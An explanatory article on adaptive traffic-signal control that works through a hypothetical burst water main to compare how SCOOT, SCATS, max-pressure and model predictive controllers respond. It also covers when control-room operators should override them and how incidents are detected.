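# When operators should override automated control: traffic signals and road incidents

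## Signals, operators and the question of when to override

In many cities, a computer now sets the timings of traffic signals. The National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015) defines adaptive signal control as the use of detection data and algorithms to adjust timings to current conditions. People in control rooms or at the roadside can override it. An override is any human action that replaces or constrains what the controller would have done. Whether it helps depends on what the person knows beyond the detector readings and on what the controller would have done without it.

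In a hypothetical example, two one-way streets, one eastbound and one northbound, cross at an adaptive signal. On a weekday morning a water main bursts under the eastbound street at the stop line, where drivers wait for green. Eastbound drivers can no longer enter the junction, but more keep arriving. The northbound street is undamaged. Nobody has phoned the control room or entered the closure in the signal system. Engineers use "incident" for an unplanned event that cuts road capacity or shifts demand. This incident is an unannounced closure, because neither the system nor its operators had warning of it.

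### How a signal divides time

A signal runs through a sequence of phases, each giving right of way to one group of movements that do not conflict. This junction needs only two phases, eastbound and northbound. The cycle length, in the National Academies' glossary, is the duration of one complete sequence. A change interval of yellow and then red on all sides follows each phase and clears the junction before the other street moves. The split is the share of the cycle that a group of movements receives as green. In a 90-second cycle with 40 seconds of green for each street and 5 seconds for each change, the split is about 44 per cent for each street. If the eastbound split is unchanged after the main bursts, the signal shows green for almost 27 minutes of every hour to a street that nobody can leave.

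Offset is the time between the start of green at one junction and the start of green at the next. Engineers choose it so that a group of vehicles leaving the first signal meets green at the second. If the next junction is 200 metres away and traffic moves at 10 metres a second, an offset of 20 seconds lets the group through without a stop. Offsets matter less when queues build up. The Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* of 2008, since replaced, advises engineers at congested junctions to look at splits and cycle length, because traffic may no longer be able to flow from one junction to the next. A signal plan is a stored set of cycle length, splits and offsets for one or more junctions.

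Detectors supply the measurements. A common type is the loop, a rectangle of wire in the road surface that responds to the metal of a vehicle above it. Loops record when a vehicle arrives and how long it stays. Brown points out in *Traffic Signal Management needs understanding and skills* that a short vehicle that has stopped and a long one that is moving slowly can produce the same reading. Engineers separate demand, the number of people who want to use a junction, from volume, the number who get through. At the burst main, eastbound demand this morning may be the same as yesterday's while eastbound volume is zero. The loop readings are ambiguous here too, because a loop registers only vehicles that stand on it or pass over it and cannot directly detect a hole in the road.

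### Fixed-time, vehicle-actuated and adaptive control

Fixed-time control in its pure form needs no detectors. Engineers prepare signal plans from past traffic counts, and a clock switches between them by time of day and day of the week. Balke, Sunkari and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic Signal Program Handbook*, a guide for American road agencies, note that even a routine switch puts the signals out of coordination until the new plan has synchronised. Under fixed-time control, the eastbound street would keep getting its 40 seconds all morning despite the burst main.

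With vehicle-actuated control, the length of each green depends on detectors. A vehicle on a detector places a call, which is a request for service. Once the phase is green, further vehicles extend it. The green ends when the gap between vehicles grows too long, or when it reaches a maximum length while someone is waiting on the other street. In fully actuated control, detectors on every approach determine whether each phase runs and for how long. Engineers set the permitted gap and the maximum in advance.

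An adaptive system recalculates signal timings, once a cycle in some products and every few seconds in others, using methods that vary by supplier. Traffic-responsive control, which is cheaper, only picks the best match from a library of stored plans. Alan Finlay, a traffic engineer who spent many years with Sydney's adaptive system SCATS, told Brown that the operator sets the outer boundaries and the system optimises within them.

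Balke and colleagues call adaptive signal control ideal for networks with, among other things, many incidents. The National Academies are less enthusiastic, reporting that most adaptive systems lag changes in demand by one or more cycles and generally cannot adjust rapidly to large surges. The two judgements are compatible, because an adaptive system may well handle an incident better than a fixed plan and still produce much worse timings than an engineer who knew the street was closed.

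### Inside a traffic management centre

The people who can make that choice mostly work in a traffic management centre, also called a control centre or operations centre. *Guide to Traffic Management Part 9* (Espada, 2016), written for Australian and New Zealand road agencies and since replaced by a later edition, says staff there monitor the network, control traffic, coordinate the response to incidents and pass information to the media. Some centres run around the clock in large purpose-built halls. In a small city, the centre may be one room with workstations for one or two part-time operators.

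The staff mostly see a map and camera pictures. The map shows congestion levels, fault alarms and the state of individual signals. Autocar's *Command and control*, a report from London's centre, describes large wall screens showing live traffic and staff using joysticks to zoom cameras in on incidents.

Cameras cover only part of the network. Kent, a county in south-east England, has more than 180 cameras at key junctions and live access to almost 800 traffic signals, according to Kent County Council's *Inside Kent's Traffic Operations Centre*. Staff can control a little over half of the signals remotely, and presumably have to send somebody out to retime the rest. Arlington, a Texas city with two major stadiums, opened a new centre in 2026 with ten workstations, nearly 200 cameras and 380 signalised junctions, according to *Arlington Opens High-Tech Traffic Management Center* by the local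 radio station KBEC. If every workstation were staffed, each operator would be responsible for an average of 38 junctions.

London works on a larger scale, with a total of 6,400 signal junctions and pedestrian crossings in January 2026, according to the trade publication Traffic Technology Today. In 2024 Transport for London, the city's transport authority, described moving almost 4,000 junctions and 1,500 crossings to a new control system, along with more than 16,000 detectors, or about three for each site. With so many sites, nobody at the control centre is watching the corner where the main has burst unless something draws their attention to it.

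Operators spend little of an ordinary day overriding automated control. Kent's staff respond to breakdowns, emergency roadworks and signal faults, answer enquiries about signal equipment and provide a public map of live traffic. They also adjust signal timings when traffic conditions require it. Arlington's system alerts engineers to failed detectors before drivers complain. On event days, staff there come in four hours before the event starts and stay for two or three hours after it ends.

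The Federal Highway Administration listed calls from the public among the most common reasons for reviewing a junction. The review it recommended is slow and careful. Staff visit at the time of day when the trouble occurs, inspect the roadside cabinet, compare the controller's settings with the records, make the change, watch the result and log it. This process, known as retiming, changes a junction's standing settings, whereas an override responds to a particular situation and should end when that situation does.

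Finlay thought that a well-configured SCATS network should not need much day-to-day intervention, and that engineers should revisit it when the road network changes, for instance when two-way streets become one-way. The National Academies insist that adaptive control is never a "set-and-forget" system. These views conflict little, because Finlay was discussing live operation and the National Academies were discussing upkeep, which includes working detectors, recalibration, trained staff and backup plans. In both accounts, operators have few occasions to intervene, such as when a main bursts.

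### Three roles for the person

A person can approve each action of an automated system, supervise it with the power to intervene, or take over by hand. In practice, these options differ in what happens if the person does nothing.

Where a person must approve each action, the software proposes it and waits. Espada gives an example from New South Wales, where the central computer system analyses the area around an incident and prompts operators to apply a response engineers have defined in advance. If the operator ignores the prompt, the response does not start. Requiring approval suits rare, large actions, but it could not work for individual signal changes. At a 90-second cycle with only two phases, Arlington's 380 junctions would produce about 30,000 changes an hour, and each of ten operators would have to approve one roughly every second.

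Operators therefore normally supervise the controller. It changes the signals without their approval, and its timings stay in force unless an operator intervenes. This is harmless on most days, but on the morning of the burst main, the eastbound street keeps whatever green time the algorithm allots it until somebody notices.

Once someone takes over the signals manually, their setting, rather than automated control, stays in force if nobody acts, even after traffic has changed or the street has reopened. Balke and colleagues write that operators need to be able to select plans manually and run an adaptive system non-adaptively, among other things. At the roadside, a police officer or engineer may also step the signals through their phases by hand.

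The same operator may move between these roles within minutes, supervising at 8:00, accepting a prepared diversion at 8:10 and setting the junction by hand at 8:15.

### The comparison that matters

Since no staff of ten could time 380 junctions by hand, a contest between person and machine would settle very little. The useful comparison is between the controller alone and the same controller with a person who sometimes intervenes. Over a given period, the benefit of having that person can be written as

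benefit = sum over all overrides of (delay under the controller alone − delay with the override)

Delay here means the extra travel time that drivers, passengers and pedestrians experience. The total must include delay on the surrounding streets as well as at the junction, because a change that clears one queue can easily create another nearby. Every override must be safe, however much delay it would save.

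Written this way, the question allows for an operator who would time signals worse than the algorithm in 99 cycles out of 100 but still helps by overriding it only in the hundredth. Overrides can also increase total delay even when most of them succeed. If eight overrides in a month save 20 vehicle-hours each and two add 50 vehicle-hours of delay each, the net saving is 60 vehicle-hours. If those two add 90 each, the net result is 20 vehicle-hours of extra delay. Incidents that the operator never hears about contribute nothing to the sum, so a centre that misses many of them can be of little use without doing any harm.

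The reason to expect a positive sum is private information, meaning relevant information that the person has and the algorithm does not. Ken McCallum, who helped to program SCATS, told Brown that local knowledge is "better than anything that you could measure". This is an engineer's judgement, not a measurement, and his example was a recurring need for a particular cycle length at a set time of day. A closed street is a clearer example of private information.

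However, an override may suspend useful work that the controller is doing. In its 2018 statement *Delivering the next generation of urban traffic management*, Transport for London credited SCOOT, the adaptive system then in use, with keeping traffic delay 13 per cent lower than it would otherwise be. The figure comes from the authority that operated the system and is not specific to incidents, but it gives some idea of what a city could lose by switching to a poorer fixed plan and leaving it running.

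The delay under the controller alone is the hardest part of the calculation to estimate, because nobody can observe it once an operator has overridden the signal. Comparing the queue before and after the override doesn't solve this, since an adaptive controller would have changed the timings in the meantime anyway. For evaluating adaptive control itself, the National Academies suggest alternating days with and without it, and simulating incident conditions. Incidents such as burst water mains can't be scheduled for alternate days, so much of the evaluation of overrides has to rely on simulation.

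In the case of the burst main, automated control works the same with or without an operator until the operator learns of the closure. After that, the controller alone would keep adjusting both greens from its detector readings. An operator could instead give most of the eastbound street's 40 seconds to northbound traffic, leaving enough time for pedestrians to cross. The value of the override is the difference in delay between these two responses, measured across the neighbouring streets until normal control resumes.

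## How adaptive control sets green time, and what an unannounced closure does to it

The controller's response to the burst main, if no operator intervened, would depend on how it calculates green time. SCOOT and SCATS run the signals in hundreds of cities. Max-pressure control and model predictive control are mainly research methods, tested mostly in simulation. All four combine live measurements with figures that engineers entered beforehand or that the software derived from normal traffic. A closure makes some of those figures wrong, and the controller keeps using them.

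### Equal saturation on a normal morning

Suppose that each street at the junction has one lane. As before, the two changes leave 80 seconds of green in each 90-second cycle. Saturation flow is the rate at which a queue discharges during green, in vehicles per hour per lane. Wei, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Virtual Traffic Police*, assume 1,800, or one vehicle every two seconds, and the example uses the same figure. A street with g seconds of green per cycle then has a capacity of

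1,800 × g / 90 = 20 × g vehicles per hour

so each second of green is worth 20 vehicles an hour.

The degree of saturation is the share of that capacity that traffic uses:

degree of saturation = q / (s × g / C)

Here q is the arriving flow, s the saturation flow, g the green time and C the cycle length. Above 100 per cent, the queue grows from cycle to cycle. *SCOOT* (Hunt, Robertson and colleagues, 1981), which introduced the system of that name, advises staying at or below 90 per cent, because serious congestion becomes likely as the figure approaches 100.

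On a normal morning 700 vehicles an hour arrive eastbound and 600 northbound. A long-standing rule is to share the green so that the busiest approaches are equally saturated. *The Model Analysis Report on the Benefits of SCATS*, by Taylor and Narupiti, traces the rule to Webster and Cobbe in the 1950s, who found that it comes close to minimising delay at a single junction. Under this rule the 80 seconds are split 7 to 6, which gives about 43 seconds eastbound and 37 northbound. Both streets are then 81 per cent saturated, and their queues clear in an average cycle.

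SCOOT and SCATS each automate a version of this rule, but they measure traffic in different places, which matters a good deal once a street closes.

### SCOOT: a modelled queue and small steps

Britain's Transport and Road Research Laboratory began work on SCOOT in 1973. Its supplier, TRL Software, says on its *SCOOT®* page that more than 350 towns and cities now use it. SCOOT's detector loops lie at the upstream end of each street, ideally just past the previous signal, so a vehicle crosses the loop well before it reaches the stop line.

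The computer records how the flow over the loop varies through the cycle. It adds a preset travel time to predict when those vehicles will arrive at the stop line. Vehicles due to arrive on red join the back of a modelled queue. When the signal turns green, the model discharges the queue at a preset saturation flow until it is empty. SCOOT therefore calculates the queue, and in the standard layout no detector at the stop line checks the result.

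A few seconds before each scheduled phase change, a routine called the split optimiser decides whether to make the change earlier, on time or later, choosing the option that gives the lowest maximum degree of saturation on the approaches to the junction. Each adjustment is 1 to 4 seconds, according to the British government's Traffic Advisory Leaflet *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1999), and only part of it carries over into the stored timings. Adding 12 seconds to a green therefore takes at least three decisions and usually more. Hunt and colleagues estimate that completely revising the splits takes several minutes. Other routines adjust the offset once a cycle and the cycle length every few minutes.

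SCOOT deliberately changes signal timings in small steps, so that a few poor decisions do little damage and it can usually identify a faulty loop before the timings have drifted far. Small steps also make it slow to respond to a sudden change, which is presumably why a 1996 version allowed larger steps during incidents.

SCOOT also measures the fraction of each cycle for which a stationary queue covers the loop. The loop is at the upstream end of the street, so a queue that covers it nearly fills the street. The optimiser then adjusts the timings to keep the queue from reaching the junction behind. When demand exceeds capacity, these adjustments roughly balance the fraction of the cycle for which each approach is full.

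The modelled queue can be wrong on an ordinary day because drivers park or turn into side roads before they reach the stop line. TRL Software's *Split Cycle and Offset Optimisation Technique* says that on complex streets the real queue often differs from the modelled one. SCOOT includes some checks. If vehicles stand on the upstream loop before the modelled queue should have reached it, the model has probably underestimated the queue. Vehicles standing on a loop in the exit street indicate that traffic cannot leave even on green.

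The original system had no comparable way to correct saturation flow. Engineers entered a value for every stop line and compared the resulting modelled queues with real ones. In a Coventry trial, journeys at one junction took about 15 per cent longer under SCOOT than under the previous control. The gap shrank to about 2 per cent after engineers corrected the saturation flows and removed a right-turn phase that was unnecessary for most of the day. Hunt and colleagues wanted future versions to calibrate saturation flow automatically, and gave the example of a parked vehicle partly obstructing the stop line.

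### SCATS: gaps between vehicles at the stop line

SCATS, which dates from the 1970s, takes its measurements at the other end of the street. In Dublin the loops are typically 4.5 metres long and lie 1.5 to 2 metres behind the stop line, according to McCann, in *A Review of SCATS Operation and Deployment in Dublin*. During green, the system times the gaps between vehicles. A dense queue leaves short, regular gaps and light traffic leaves long ones. SCATS has its own formula for the degree of saturation:

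DS = [g − (T − n × t)] / g

In this formula, g is the green time, T the total time the loop was empty, n the number of vehicles and t the average gap at the highest flow the loop has recorded. In effect, SCATS subtracts the unused green time, T − n × t. With a green of 40 seconds and a t of 1 second, DS is 100 per cent if 20 vehicles cross with 20 seconds of gaps between them. If only 12 cross and the gaps total 28 seconds, T − n × t is 16 seconds and DS is 60 per cent.

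Engineers do not have to enter a saturation flow, since SCATS finds the maximum flow for each loop from its own data and updates it whenever a higher flow occurs. This works well for ordinary calibration but does little for a closure, because a blocked lane never exceeds the stored maximum and so leaves it unchanged. SCATS does raise an alarm if a whole day's highest flow falls too far below the maximum, but this check needs a full day of data, so the alarm comes too late to help during a morning peak.

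To choose a split, SCATS predicts how each alternative would change the degree of saturation:

projected DS = current DS × current green / proposed green

In one of McCann's examples, an approach with half the cycle is 67 per cent saturated. Giving it 55 per cent of the cycle lowers its projected saturation to 61 per cent. SCATS adopts the split with the lowest maximum saturation across the approaches. Depending on how engineers set it up, it either picks from stored splits or shifts a few percentage points of the cycle each time. In McCann's second example, two phases have 56 and 44 per cent of the cycle and are 82 and 70 per cent saturated. Moving three points to the busier phase brings the projections to 78 and 75 per cent, the closest match among the available splits. Separately, the roadside controller can end a green early or skip a phase, as in vehicle-actuated control.

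The projection assumes that extra green will let more vehicles through. At the burst main that is false.

### Max-pressure control: the queue behind minus the queue ahead

Max-pressure control gives green to the movements with the largest weighted difference between upstream and downstream queues. The method came from radio networks, which use the same rule to choose which link transmits next. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains that each junction needs only measurements from its own approaches and exits, with no central computer or demand forecast.

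For a movement from street l into street m, the controller calculates a weight:

w(l,m) = z(l,m) − Σ r(m,p) × z(m,p)

The first term is the queue waiting to make the movement. The second adds up the queues on street m for each onward street p, each multiplied by its turning share r, the proportion of vehicles on m that continue to p. The pressure of a phase is the sum over the movements it serves:

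P = Σ w(l,m) × c(l,m)

where c is the average saturation flow. The phase with the highest pressure gets the green until the next decision. If 14 vehicles wait eastbound and 4 stand on the exit street, the eastbound weight is 10. With 12 waiting northbound and 6 beyond, the northbound weight is 6. The saturation flows are equal here, so the eastbound street gets the green. Some versions keep a fixed cycle and divide the green in proportion to pressure.

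Max-pressure control is attractive because it is mathematically guaranteed to keep a network's queues from growing without limit if any control method could. The proof takes average saturation flows as given and assumes fixed turning shares and streets that can hold any number of vehicles. It also requires each movement's average capacity to exceed its average demand over time. A closed movement has no capacity, so the guarantee does not apply while drivers keep arriving for it, and no other controller could offer one.

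A wrong saturation flow is more serious than wrong turning shares. Al Asif and colleagues warn that incidents alter turning shares, which may worsen performance. But *A Micro-Simulation Study of the Generalized Proportional Allocation Traffic Signal Control* (2019) found no significant drop in performance when a max-pressure controller used wrong turning shares in a simulated grid of streets. Saturation flow, however, multiplies the whole weight. If c stays at 1,800 on a street where the true figure is zero, every vehicle stuck in the queue adds to the pressure for green time, which cannot help it.

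### Model predictive control: simulate, apply one step, repeat

Model predictive control simulates candidate timings a short way ahead, applies the first step of the best and then repeats the calculation with new measurements. Wei and colleagues give the general form, which in slightly simplified notation is:

minimise F(x(t), u(t)) + F(x(t+1), u(t+1)) + … + F(x(t+H), u(t+H))

subject to x(s+1) = f(x(s), u(s); φ) at every step s

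The state x contains the queues, and x(t) is their current measured or estimated value. The controller chooses the green times u, which have minimum and maximum limits and a fixed total. F is the quantity to be minimized, such as delay, and H is how far ahead the simulation runs. The function f is a traffic model that predicts the next state. Its parameters φ include saturation flows and usually turning shares, and the model also specifies which streets connect.

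Re-measuring at every step corrects many errors. For example, if more vehicles arrive than the model predicted, the next calculation starts from the longer queue. However, the new measurement updates x but not φ.

Suppose long queues stand on both streets and the controller considers 55 seconds of green for eastbound traffic, which the burst main has blocked, and 25 for northbound. At one vehicle every two seconds, the model predicts that 40 vehicles will leave in the cycle. Only 12 or 13 do, all of them northbound. The next cycle starts with correct queue lengths but the same wrong discharge rate, so the controller repeats the mistake.

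When queues are long enough to use all the green, the model predicts 40 departures however the controller divides the time, so the other terms in its objective function determine the split. The objective function in *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) adds waiting time to queue length, which is a sensible way to stop a few drivers from waiting indefinitely. In a controller whose model has not been corrected for the closure, it would give more green to the closed street, where drivers have waited longest. Nguyen and colleagues point out that with conventional traffic models, someone must translate each incident into parameters such as reduced capacities and changed turning shares, which nobody can do for a closure they haven't been told about.

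Wei and colleagues offer some evidence that the saturation flow figure is the cause. They simulated a crash that blocked every lane of one approach in heavy traffic. Adjusting the parameters for the blocked lanes cut average delay by 24 per cent under max-pressure control and 14 per cent under model predictive control.

### Where the closure lies

A street closure can be harmless or very disruptive, depending on how far it is from the signal. The table shows what each method would probably do with no information about the incident, based on that method's rules and formulas.

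| Method | Closure at the stop line | Closure just past the junction | Closure far upstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOOT | May improve the timings at first, then wastes green | Copes in part if the exit queue covers a loop | Copes |
| SCATS | Depends on where the first driver stops | Wastes green | Copes |
| Max-pressure control | Wastes green | Copes if the formula allows for full streets | Copes |
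| Model predictive control | Wastes green | Copes if the model limits how many vehicles the exit can hold | Copes |

A closure far upstream is easy for adaptive control to handle. If the main had burst several junctions to the west, few eastbound vehicles would reach this signal. The detectors would correctly register light traffic, and each method would move green time to the northbound approach. SCATS could skip the eastbound phase altogether. Adaptive control can handle disruption well when its detectors measure it correctly. After a 1993 baseball game in Toronto, which changed how many vehicles arrived but closed no streets, delays under SCOOT were 61 per cent lower than under the city's fixed plans, according to the Traffic Advisory Leaflet.

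A closure just past the junction fills the exit street. Vehicles waiting eastbound then have a green signal but no room ahead, and any that move forward may stop in the middle of the crossing. The max-pressure formula subtracts the vehicles on the exit street from those waiting to enter it, which helps, but not always enough. If the exit street is full with 20 vehicles and 30 are waiting, the weight is 30 − 20 = 10. This is still positive, so the controller may send more vehicles towards the full street.

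Gregoire and colleagues, in *Capacity-aware back-pressure traffic signal control* (2013), identified the assumption of unlimited queue space as the weakness and based pressure on how full each street is. If the approach can hold 33 vehicles, the simplest form of this correction gives the movement a weight of 30/33 − 20/20, or about −0.09, so the northbound street gets the green instead. The correction depends on measuring the exit queue. In the standard formula, a street that leads out of the controlled network contributes nothing to the second term, so a jam there doesn't affect the weight.

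SCOOT's response to a full exit depends on the position of the next loop, which is usually just past the junction. If the closure is beyond the loop, stationary vehicles cover the loop and SCOOT can correct its queue prediction. If the closure is between the junction and the loop, no vehicle reaches the loop and the exit appears to be empty. In the layout McCann describes, SCATS has no detector at the near end of the exit street. Its stop-line loop registers a vehicle that stands still throughout the green, and the formula then gives a very high degree of saturation.

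A closure is worst at the stop line, where the example puts it. A long queue stands on the approach while the exit street empties, and max-pressure control gives the most green in exactly those conditions. Correcting for full streets does not help, because the exit street has room. Partial blockages can produce the same result. In *Position weighted backpressure intersection control for urban networks* (2018), Li and Jabari simulated incidents that blocked one or two of three lanes and found that both the standard and the capacity-aware versions could keep giving green to the affected movement. With two lanes blocked, traffic did not recover under either version or under fixed timings.

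Standard max-pressure control can waste only a limited amount of green. As the northbound queue grows, its pressure eventually exceeds that of the stationary eastbound queue, and the signal changes. If the detectors can measure queues that long, northbound traffic then receives enough green to keep its queue stable at about the level of the eastbound one, though this is still a poor outcome.

Versions that measure waiting time lack this safeguard. Al Asif and colleagues describe one that uses the time since the first vehicle in each queue entered the network. That time keeps growing while a driver is stuck behind the hole, and northbound drivers could match it only by waiting equally long.

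SCOOT would probably work quite well for the first few minutes. Its model clears the eastbound queue during each green, although no real vehicle moves. As drivers begin to avoid the closed street, fewer vehicles cross the eastbound loop and more cross the northbound one, so SCOOT starts to move green time northbound. This is the correct response, although SCOOT is reacting only to the change in traffic and has not detected the hole. When the real queue reaches the upstream loop, the congestion logic registers the eastbound street as full for the entire cycle and moves green time back to it.

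With SCATS, the outcome can depend on where the first driver stops. If the car stands on the loop throughout a 43-second green, the loop records no gaps. SCATS counts vehicles as the number of gaps plus one, so n is 1, and with a t of 1 second the degree of saturation is 44/43, or 102 per cent. A northbound queue discharging at the maximum rate also gives a reading of about 100 per cent. Because the two approaches appear almost equally saturated, SCATS is unlikely to change the split much. If the driver stops a car's length further back, clear of the loop, the eastbound reading falls almost to zero. SCATS then cuts the eastbound green to its minimum or skips the phase, which solves the problem even though the system has no information about the burst main.

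### The burst main in numbers

After the closure, no eastbound traffic gets through the junction. Suppose 400 of the 700 eastbound drivers each hour divert to the northbound street and reach the same junction from there, raising northbound demand from 600 to 1,000 vehicles an hour. The other 300 join the stationary queue or leave the area.

A controller that gives more green to the longer queue, up to a limit that engineers have set, would raise the eastbound green to its maximum of 55 seconds because that queue does not move. Northbound traffic would get the remaining 25 seconds. An operator who knew about the closure would instead cut the eastbound green to its minimum of 15 seconds.

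| Timing after the closure | Eastbound green | Northbound green | Northbound capacity per hour | Northbound queue at a demand of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal split left unchanged | 43 s | 37 s | 740 | Grows by 260 an hour |
| Queue-driven controller at its limit | 55 s | 25 s | 500 | Grows by 500 an hour |
| Eastbound cut to its minimum | 15 s | 65 s | 1,300 | Clears, with 300 to spare |

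The queue-driven controller does worse than no adaptation, because the northbound queue would grow about half as fast if the normal split were left in place. Adaptive control usually outperforms a fixed plan because a long queue usually means a street needs more green, but at the burst main the length of the queue shows only how long the street has been closed.

An operator would not need to find the ideal setting. Each second of green serves 20 vehicles an hour, so northbound traffic needs 50 seconds to meet a demand of 1,000 vehicles an hour. Any eastbound green of 30 seconds or less would stop the queue from growing, although exactly 30 would leave no margin for a busy few minutes.

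These figures are based on the simplifying assumptions that demand is steady, every diverted driver comes back through this junction, the 15-second minimum gives pedestrians enough time to cross, and the cycle stays at 90 seconds. SCOOT would lengthen the cycle as saturation rose above 90 per cent, which would add a little capacity because signal changes would take up a smaller share of the time.

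The most important simplification is that the controller stays at its eastbound limit. Many controllers, including those that use max-pressure control, would start giving green back to northbound traffic once its queue was long enough. Growth of 500 vehicles an hour is therefore plausible for the first few minutes, which is long enough to cause trouble at the next junction, but it is probably too high for a whole morning.

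### Spillback and misleading detectors

At about 6 metres per vehicle, one lane of a 200-metre street holds 33 vehicles. A northbound queue growing by 500 vehicles an hour fills such a street in four minutes. The eastbound street also fills, in less than seven minutes if 300 drivers an hour keep joining the stationary queue.

Spillback occurs when a queue grows until it blocks the junction upstream. Drivers at that junction may have a green signal but no space to move into. Some enter anyway and block traffic on the other street, which then cannot use its green time even though its road beyond the junction is clear. Taylor and Narupiti call the queue at the original bottleneck primary congestion and the blocking of other junctions secondary congestion. Hunt and colleagues describe a domino effect that can spread over large areas of a town.

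Good signal timing can keep congestion from spreading. *The Role of On-line Urban Signal Control in Congestion and Incident Detection*, a 1997 paper by Bielefeldt, Bretherton and Toomey, suggests turning the signal red for the street that feeds the full one before the exit is blocked, so that traffic on the crossing street can use all of its green. Bretherton had helped to design SCOOT, yet the paper lists it, along with SCATS and three European systems, as designed for unsaturated traffic. It says that none of them had general procedures for managing congestion and incidents at the time, although some could partly respond.

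Spillback also distorts the measurements that any automatic response depends on. A loop under a stationary vehicle counts no passing traffic, which suggests an empty street, even though its constant occupancy suggests a full one. SCOOT uses both measures, but Hunt and colleagues note that once a stationary queue covers the upstream loop, the recorded pattern no longer depends only on the traffic approaching from upstream and becomes less useful for coordinating signals.

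A permanently covered loop also cannot show how far the queue extends beyond it. In the example, both streets are full, so the eastbound and northbound loops give similar readings, even though only one of the queues would move if it had more green. More sophisticated detectors have a related problem. Nguyen and colleagues describe controllers that measure queues only on the short turning lanes near the stop line. Such a controller may select timings that hold vehicles further back, where they are not counted in the total it is designed to reduce.

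A detector that registers no vehicles can cause the opposite error. A loop registers nothing when its street is closed upstream, when vehicles stop short of it or when its wire breaks, and the burst could easily break the wire of a loop at the stop line. Software that treated a broken loop as an empty street would give too little green to the traffic that was there. Since 1996, SCOOT has therefore been able to replace a faulty detector's readings with historic data. This is sensible on a normal day, but if the software classed the loop on a closed street as faulty, the model would assume an ordinary morning's traffic and set aside green for several hundred vehicles an hour that were not there.

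## How a control room finds out about a closure

Drivers at the front of the eastbound queue can see the burst main straight away, but the operators who could retime the signal don't know about it until a report or an alarm reaches them. The Federal Highway Administration's *Best Practices in Traffic Incident Management* (2010) lists four problems at this stage: slow detection, inconsistent notification, inaccurate reports and overloaded dispatchers.

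### From the street to the operator

The table gives a rough judgement of each way a control room can learn of an unannounced closure. Actual times vary a good deal between cities.

| Source | Speed | Reliability | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop detectors | Minutes, once traffic has changed | Many false alarms | Cause and likely duration |
| Cameras | Immediate, if an operator is watching the right one | High within view | Anything out of view, and how long repairs will take |
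| Police and bus radio | Minutes, once an officer or bus reaches the scene | Usually high | Conditions on neighbouring streets |
| Calls from the public | Minutes | Mixed, as callers may give the wrong street or direction | Often whether the whole street is closed |
| Navigation-app reports | Minutes on a busy street, longer on a quiet one | Mixed, better when several users agree | Often the cause, and whether the closure is official |
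| Contractors' notices | Days ahead for planned work, late or never for emergencies | Good on place and cause, weaker on exact times | Unplanned events |

*Improving road incident detection algorithm performance with contextual data* (Evans, 2020) cites an estimate that in 1992 medical services took an average of 4.28 minutes to hear of a crash on a major American road. Mobile phones have presumably shortened that time. News of a burst water main is less likely to reach the traffic control centre, because the first caller may ring the water company, whose staff may not think to pass it on.

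Formal agreements between organisations do not always close such gaps. Maryland's police and highway administration signed one so that transport staff would hear of every relevant incident, whichever officer was in charge. But incident managers in Baltimore rated its effectiveness as low, according to the Federal Highway Administration.

Contractors can report their own work as it starts. SMUG's *Mobile Traffic Management* (2026), a presentation from Hamilton in New Zealand, describes a web link that lets road crews switch traffic signals off and on from their phones. The city receives a text each time a crew uses the link. The city issued 27 links in six months, for jobs including resurfacing, manhole inspections and emergency works. At the burst main, this would help only once a repair crew had arrived.

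Vehicles can also supply data without anyone making a report. Hamilton measures travel times from Bluetooth signals, but when queues are long, a change in signal timings can take ten minutes or more to show up in those times. One reason is that the system can't time a vehicle until it finishes a stretch of road, which a driver stuck behind the hole can't do.

### Comparing current traffic with usual traffic

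INGRID is an incident detection program built for SCOOT. *Traffic Monitoring and Congestion Management in the SCOOT Urban Traffic Control System* (Bretherton, Wood and Raha, 1998) describes it as part of SCOOT version 3.1, along with ASTRID, a database of past traffic. INGRID uses the flow over each loop and the loop's occupancy, the share of time that vehicles cover it. One algorithm checks these figures for sudden changes, and a second compares them with ASTRID's record of usual traffic.

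Both algorithms use means and standard deviations to judge how abnormal the current figures are, according to Cherrett, Waterson and colleagues (2002), in *Improved Network Monitoring using UTC detector data*. The basic idea is

z = (current value − usual value) / standard deviation

Suppose the first eastbound loop beyond the junction usually counts 17 vehicles a cycle at this hour, with a standard deviation of 4. If the count falls to 1, z is −4, far outside ordinary variation. INGRID indicates an incident when abnormal conditions have lasted one minute, and gives the report more weight after three minutes. It needs data from two consecutive loops to detect an incident on the road between them.

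At the burst main, the loop beyond the junction would stop detecting traffic almost at once. The loop at the upstream end of the closed street would count normal traffic until the queue covered it, after about three to seven minutes depending on how many drivers diverted. The two loops would then show a full street leading into an empty one. This is good evidence of a blockage, but a crash, a broken-down lorry or a signal stuck on red would produce the same pattern.

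SCATS has no upstream loops, so its Unusual Congestion Monitor instead looks for lanes with a high degree of saturation but a much lower flow than expected (Koorey, McMillan and Nicholson, 2014, *Effectiveness of Incident Management on Network Reliability*). High saturation normally means that many vehicles are crossing the stop line. If few are crossing, vehicles are probably standing on the loop during green because a queue ahead is blocking them. When this lasts longer than a preset number of minutes, the junction appears on the operator's screen.

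At the burst main, the monitor has the same weakness as the SCATS split calculation, because both depend on where the first driver stops. A car standing on the loop should trigger the monitor, but one that stops short of it will not. In that case, the first alert might come from the next junction to the west, once the queue reached it, and operators would start looking in the wrong place. *Working document of user needs and user requirements for incident detection systems*, from the European research project RAIDER, lists inaccurate locations among the faults that directly affect road authorities' operations, along with false alarms and delays.

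### Detection rates on real streets

An evaluation in Southampton, England, suggested that INGRID could detect every severe incident after 5.5 minutes, with one unconfirmed message every two hours. That is good for severe incidents, but still slow for the burst main, where the northbound street could fill in four minutes.

Southampton also tested a newer program called RAID, which needs only one loop to detect an incident. Every 30 seconds it calculates the average time a vehicle spends on the loop and the average gap between vehicles. Long times and short gaps indicate a slow, dense queue. The developers suggested raising an alarm when the average time on the loop stayed above about 1.1 seconds off-peak, or 2.5 seconds in the peaks, for more than three minutes.

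Cherrett and colleagues report a 2001 trial on two main roads, with 74 detectors running 12 hours a day for 167 days. RAID raised 515 alarms, while operators logged 81 incidents. RAID detected 69 per cent of the incidents on one road and 92 per cent on the other, about 67 in all. The team attributed the lower rate to five incidents that caused no congestion, but those were only about half of the ten that RAID missed on that road.

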